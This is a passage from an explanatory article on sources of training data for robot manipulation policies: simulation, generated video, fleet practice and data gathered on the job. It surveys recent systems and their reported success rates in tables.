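*KnowDemo* (2026) tested this approach by training π0.5 further on only simulated demonstrations derived from human video, then running 20 trials of each task on a real robot. The robot succeeded in 50 to 70% of trials, on tasks such as putting something in a drawer and closing it. It failed when something blocked the camera's view, or when the microwave or drawers were in positions unlike those in the simulated data. Randomising these positions more widely might fix the second problem. The policies needed no teleoperation of the test tasks, but they still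 relied on what π0.5 had learned from real robots.

### Practice after imitation

In most of these studies, the simulator supplied demonstrations for a policy to copy. Vedder would instead have the policy practice in the simulator. He argues from the history of language models, which were first trained to imitate text. When such a model lacked an answer, it produced a confident guess, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of doubt does. Learning only from observation also gave the model no way to correct its errors about cause and effect. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems by scoring complete attempts on whether they reached the right answer.

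Vedder argues that robot policies have similar trouble with reliability, and that people can't keep stepping in to correct them on every new task, the way the operators did for Liu and colleagues' towel fold. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the solution is to copy real tasks into conventional simulators and have the policies practise there.

Imitation comes first so that the policy sometimes succeeds in simulation and can learn from those successes. If the reward is for a folded towel, a policy that moves at random will probably never earn it, and so never learn. A policy that can already fold the towel once in ten tries will succeed about 1,000 times in 10,000 simulated attempts, and training can make the actions it took in those successes more likely.

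The comparison with language models is weaker for the simulator, because a program that checks a sum is always right, whereas a simulated towel only approximates a real one. A policy that practises for long enough may find movements that work only because of errors in the contact solver, such as balancing a cup on an edge where real friction wouldn't hold it. Engineers can make this less likely with randomisation and with comparisons like those of World Labs. Walking robots show that practice in simulation can transfer to the real world. MolmoBot and InternData-A1 don't show whether this is also true for handling objects, because their policies learned by copying rather than by practising.

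### Generated clips as demonstrations

A physics engine needs a shape and a set of physical properties for every object. A video generator needs only a picture to start from, and it can show cloth or liquid without anyone modelling them. Nvidia's *DreamGen* (2025) used one to create demonstrations of tasks that nobody had performed with the robot. The method has four steps:

1. Train a video generator further on recordings of the robot, so that it learns how the robot's body moves.
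2. Give it a starting image and an instruction, and have it generate a video of the robot doing something new.
3. Use inverse dynamics or latent actions to estimate the commands behind the generated movements.
4. Train a policy on the videos and the estimated commands.

For the main experiment, people teleoperated the humanoid through a single pick-and-place task in one laboratory. Both the video generator and the inverse dynamics model learned about the robot from these recordings alone. Nvidia then generated 50 clips for each new task and trained policies only on those clips. The robot carried out 22 new actions, working in ten new environments as well as the original laboratory.

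The generator must have learned the new actions mostly from its earlier training on other video. The pick-and-place recordings showed how the robot's arms move, and the inverse dynamics model could apply that to a different task. The experiment is therefore some of the clearest evidence that operators don't have to demonstrate every action. It also fits the Stanford finding that inverse dynamics can be learned from movements unrelated to the task.

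Nvidia trained policies for simulated kitchen tasks with between zero and 240,000 generated clips. Each tenfold increase in clips raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The clips helped whether a policy had few real demonstrations or many.

Generated clips can still be wrong, as the study by Renmin University and Meituan showed when a simulated robot tried to follow such videos directly. Training a policy on 50 clips reduces the effect of these errors somewhat, because errors that differ from clip to clip partly cancel out. But the policy would learn any error that all the clips share, such as a gripper that always closes too early.

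### Steering a generated robot

DreamGen's generator responds to a written instruction, so nobody can control the movement in detail. In *RynnWorld-Latent*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a model at Alibaba that responds to robot commands. An operator moves as if steering a real robot, and software converts the movement into commands. The model then generates the video that a real robot's cameras would record. The operator watches and reacts to this video while the computer stores the images and commands as a demonstration. The model is a learned version of forward dynamics, the function F.

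To build it, the team first trained a video generator on 6,190 hours of robot recordings, simulation and human video, using latent actions to give these sources a common format. The team then adapted the model with 95% of the 3,850 episodes it had collected on its own two robots across six tasks.

They tested policies based on π0.5 on four tasks, with 35 real trials of each. The tests used two robots, one with two arms and five-fingered hands and the other with grippers and wheels.

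| Training data | Place plate | Wipe plate | Serve steak | Clear plates | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated teleoperation only | 57.1% | 54.3% | 28.6% | 31.4% | 42.9% |
| Real demonstrations only | 82.9% | 77.1% | 40.0% | 45.7% | 61.4% |
| Both | 91.4% | 91.4% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Real, plus clips made from human video | 94.3% | 97.1% | 60.0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |

Generated demonstrations alone gave about 70% as many successes as real ones on every task. That is respectable for a robot that existed only as video, but too low for them to replace real demonstrations yet. Adding them to the real demonstrations raised the overall success rate by 12 percentage points. With 140 trials in each row, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 30 experiments.

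The data in the last row came from a different method that needed no operator. The team took existing videos of people, replaced the hands in the first frame with the robot's, and had the model continue the scene with the original motion. This produced about 800 hours of video. Separate software worked out the robot commands, so they may not match the video exactly. The clips still helped more than the generated teleoperation did, though Zhao and colleagues note that this policy also had extra training, which could account for some of the gain.

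Steering a generated robot doesn't require a real robot, but it still takes an operator's time. Handheld grippers don't require a robot either, and they record real contact, so they are probably better for tasks that people can act out themselves. A generated robot is more useful when the scene is hard to set up, or when the robot's hands move differently from a person's. Making clips from human video could scale further, because each clip takes almost no additional human work.

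### What people still have to provide

Some of these systems are advertised as needing no real data, but this can be true of the whole model or only of the last stage of its training.

| System | Robot recordings made by people | Other human work |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | None | Programs for the skills, virtual objects and scenes |
| InternData-A1, ten tasks tested without real data | None | Programs for 18 skills, scanned clothes |
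| World Labs | Not for training the policy | Demonstrations and measurements for the copy |
| *KnowDemo* | None for the task, but π0.5's pretraining used them | Videos of people |
| DreamGen | One task in one place | Instructions and starting images |
| RynnWorld-Latent | 3,850 episodes, plus about 3,800 hours from other collections | Operators, or videos of people |

The first two rows contain no teleoperation, so it isn't strictly necessary for a robot that picks things up or closes a microwave, but people had to write a program for each skill. For the imaginary household robot, simulation makes new objects and settings very easy to add, but each of the 1,000 actions still needs its own program, or a reward and enough practice. Coding agents may soon write most of these programs. Until they do, DreamGen's method has an advantage for new actions, because a person only has to describe the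 action in words.

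## Data that robots gather themselves

A robot can also collect data while working on its own. Its recordings include the motor commands, which passive video lacks, and the dropped objects and repeated attempts that teleoperators try to avoid.

Goldberg prefers data that robots gather themselves to simulation and internet video. He points out that industry already runs thousands of robots around the clock, but companies save little of the data, partly because jobs such as welding car bodies hardly vary. He would start with jobs where the objects vary but the task and the surroundings mostly don't. Conventional engineering, such as motion planning, would make a robot reliable enough to sell sooner than learning alone could. The data recorded on the job would then improve the robot's work and help engineers teach it a related skill. One of his examples is Waymo's robot taxis. Remote operators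 guide them through unfamiliar situations, and the cars' recordings helped Waymo add skills such as merging on highways.

### What Ambi learned from its packages

Goldberg's other example is his own company, Ambi Robotics, whose 22 years of recordings have since grown. By February 2026, the company reported totals of over 250,000 hours and 150 million packages (Ambi Robotics, 2026), or about one package every six seconds. If "a few" drops an hour means three, a machine drops about one package in 200.

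*PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes how Ambi used a tenth of the data it had in January 2025. The company pretrained a model on 20 million images to reconstruct one camera's view from another's, then trained it to estimate depth and to predict where suction cups would hold a package. Its errors on these last two tasks were 19% and 16% lower, respectively, than those of the models Ambi had been using. Neither task involves learning movements from recorded motor commands, so these results don't show what 22 years of robot actions could teach a policy.

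Pretraining on public image collections instead of Ambi's own increased the error in estimating depth by 23%. That is a good reason to collect data on the job, but it also suggests that images of packages may prepare a robot poorly for work in a kitchen. Goldberg's talk *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025) makes the suitably limited claim that Ambi's data closes the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

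### Three robots on the job

Several companies have reported long or demanding runs on a single job. The first two results below are from 董, and the third is from 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

| Robot | Job | Duration | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Consumer-electronics line in Nanchang, China | Six days, over ten hours a day | Almost 65,000 operations, 99.99% successful |
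| Dyna Robotics | Folding napkins | 24 hours without human help | Over 800 napkins |
| Apptronik's Apollo 2, running Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Picking metal brackets in assembly order at two Mercedes-Benz plants | Not disclosed | 96% successful |

AgiBot's success rate means six or seven failures in the whole run, compared with 2,600 at a rate of 96%. The Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind, which developed the model, did not disclose how many attempts it counted. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production lines.

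High reliability on one job is weak evidence that a robot can do new tasks. AgiBot's 65,000 operations all involved the same parts arriving at the same workstation. Engineers can fix almost every cause of failure in that situation without the robot ever having to work out what to do with an unfamiliar object. Gemini Robotics 2.5 was much less consistent across other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took down a hanging mug 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time.

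A reliable robot also produces less of the most useful data. Dyna's chief scientist told the July forum that the most valuable recordings show a robot making a mistake, recovering and finishing the task. A robot that fails once a day records very few such recoveries. It would have recorded many more when new, but a factory has little reason to keep a robot that often fails.

### Practising one job with 96 robots

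A company can have its robots practise before customers will pay for their work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this with up to 96 AgiBot robots on five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories. People trained a policy for each task, first with demonstrations and then with corrections. The robots then worked by themselves, while operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

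The method learns from failures without copying them. When an attempt fails, software takes about three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments.

| Stage of training | Average success on the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% |
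| Human corrections | 81.0% |
| Practice without corrections | 97.3% |

Each final policy was tested in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. Six teleoperators succeeded at the same tasks about 81% of the time, so practice made the robots more reliable than human operators. Copying people would be unlikely to achieve that on its own, although the largest gain still came from human corrections.

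Practice also needed a large fleet to improve results. On phone packing, the policy started with a 79.2% success rate. With each robot practising for the same amount of time, eight robots lowered that rate, 16 raised it to 86.7% and 96 raised it to 98.3%. The choice of training examples mattered too. When the 16-robot version trained on randomly chosen successful attempts, its success rate fell to 64.2%.

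These were separate policies, one for each job. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained a single policy on eight tasks with 16 robots and reached an average of 95%, with people stepping in to correct it. Other attempts have gained less. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a vision-language model switches between the policy and scripted skills, and both the model and the policy learn from the robot's work. Success on held-out tests of three real tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

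### Repairing failed attempts with human video

A failed attempt shows which action didn't work, but not which one would have. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies this missing information using models trained on human video, in a method called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction.

In one study, researchers pretrained three models on about a million video samples of people handling objects. One is a policy, one predicts what an action will do (forward dynamics), and one estimates how close a scene is to success. The robot then made about 400 practice attempts in three hours, without teleoperation, so that the last two models could adapt to its body. For each task, the policy also learned from 25 teleoperated demonstrations.

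After the robot fails, the method looks for a better action in four steps:

1. Take a moment from the failed attempt and find a similar moment in a successful one.
2. Generate several candidate actions, each a different blend of what the policy would do in the two scenes.
3. Predict the outcome of each candidate, and estimate how close that outcome is to success.
4. Train the policy on the candidate with the highest estimate.

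The blend is needed because an action that worked in one scene may miss the object in another. If v_now is the direction in which the policy would adjust a noisy action for the present scene, and v_success the direction for the successful one, each candidate follows

v = v_now + w(v_success − v_now),

where w is a random number between 0.1 and 1.

Two rounds of 20 attempts per task raised average success from 40% to 81% on seven tasks with two kinds of robot. The 40% baseline is behaviour cloning on the 25 demonstrations alone, so the improvement includes the benefit of the extra attempts. Chen and colleagues measured that benefit separately on five of the tasks, with 75 trials of each version.

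| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| With the robot's own attempts, uncorrected | 62.7% |
| With imagined attempts from the same models | 70.7% |
| With corrected failures | 85.3% |

About half of the gain therefore came from the attempts and half from the corrections. The team also tested the corrections directly by putting the robot back into 30 situations where it had failed. The robot recovered 19 times with the candidate correction the models ranked highest, and once with the one they ranked lowest.

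The experiment also compared human video with teleoperation. When the team instead pretrained all three models on the same amount of teleoperated data from DROID, final success on the five tasks was only 61.3%. Human video prepared the robot better in this test, though the reason isn't clear because the two collections differ in viewpoint and tasks. Human video could help a robot with its own practice as well as teach it what people do.

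The method works best on small errors. Chen and colleagues examined 37 failures. The method produced usable corrections from all 14 in which the gripper was only slightly off course, typically by less than 3 cm, and from 10 of the 15 with larger errors. In the other eight, the task could no longer be completed, but the method still generated training examples from three. People had to reset every scene and label every outcome.

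### A second robot to rearrange the table

When robots practice a task, the work of resetting the scene between attempts is easy to overlook. On a sorting line the next package arrives by itself, but a folded towel has to be unfolded before the robot can try again. *WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026) had robots do the resetting.

An operator selects an object in the camera image, specifies how to grasp it and clicks on the spot where it should go. The robot arm carries out the task once, pausing before it grasps and places the object so the operator can check and correct the movement. The arm then repeats the task unsupervised, putting the object back in a new position each time. A second robot adds and moves other objects, and the lighting changes. The software also makes the arm approach the object slightly off target so the recordings include corrections.

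The team used eight checked demonstrations, one for each of eight coloured blocks, to produce 480 automatic ones. They trained π0.5 further on different sets of demonstrations and ran 24 trials in each condition.

| Training data | Block anywhere on the table | With 11 other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 16 demonstrations set up by a person | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 184 automatic, with the block's position varied | 45.8% | Not tested |
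| 480 automatic, with other objects added | 95.8% | 66.7% |

The last row has 30 times as much data as the first, so the test doesn't show that an automatic demonstration is as good as one set up by a person. Comparing human time is more useful. The operator spent about eight minutes on the demonstrations used to produce the 480 automatic ones, while the 16 in the baseline would have taken about 16 minutes at the same speed.

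The added variety was narrow, since the robot only picked up and placed blocks it had trained on. It also seems to have relied on colour to find the target. It succeeded only 20.8% of the time when the target was surrounded by six objects of the same colour, compared with 77.8% when those objects had the same shape but different colours. WorldAug covers new positions and clutter efficiently, but a person still has to specify each new action. Using it for folding laundry or pouring would also require a robot that can crumple the shirt or refill the jug between attempts.

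### Does a robot have to be useful first?

Robots could supply enough hours of data if they had enough jobs. AgiBot's 15,000 robots, working ten hours a day, would record 55 million hours a year, more than half of Yao's target. Getting varied data is harder, because customers pay for robots that are already reliable, and so far those robots do narrow jobs. Goldberg acknowledges that the general-purpose robots that would collect the right data don't exist yet.

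The tasks that most need data are therefore the hardest to learn on the job, because few households would pay for a robot that often fails at them. An earlier Google robot model tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

A robot can gather some data by practising before it is useful enough for anyone to hire. In the first stage of Chen and colleagues' experiment, a robot tried simple actions suggested by a vision-language model, such as closing a drawer, and 72.8% of its attempts succeeded without any teleoperation. But the attempts mostly involved simple contact with objects, and a company has to pay for practice that earns nothing.

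Robots can also gather data while remote operators help them when needed. If each robot needs help for three minutes an hour, one operator could in principle look after 20 robots, though fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. A robot that needs help half the time would take up half of an operator's time. This approach still uses teleoperation, but mainly where the policy fails, which is also where new data is most valuable.

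Goldberg's plan depends most on whether each job makes the next substantially easier to learn. Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them, which he calls a very different skill, and Satish and colleagues describe PRIME-1 as a basis for the stacking machine. They don't say how much less stacking data that machine needed as a result. If each new job takes nearly as much data and engineering as the last, the plan will produce many specialised robots rather than a general-purpose one.
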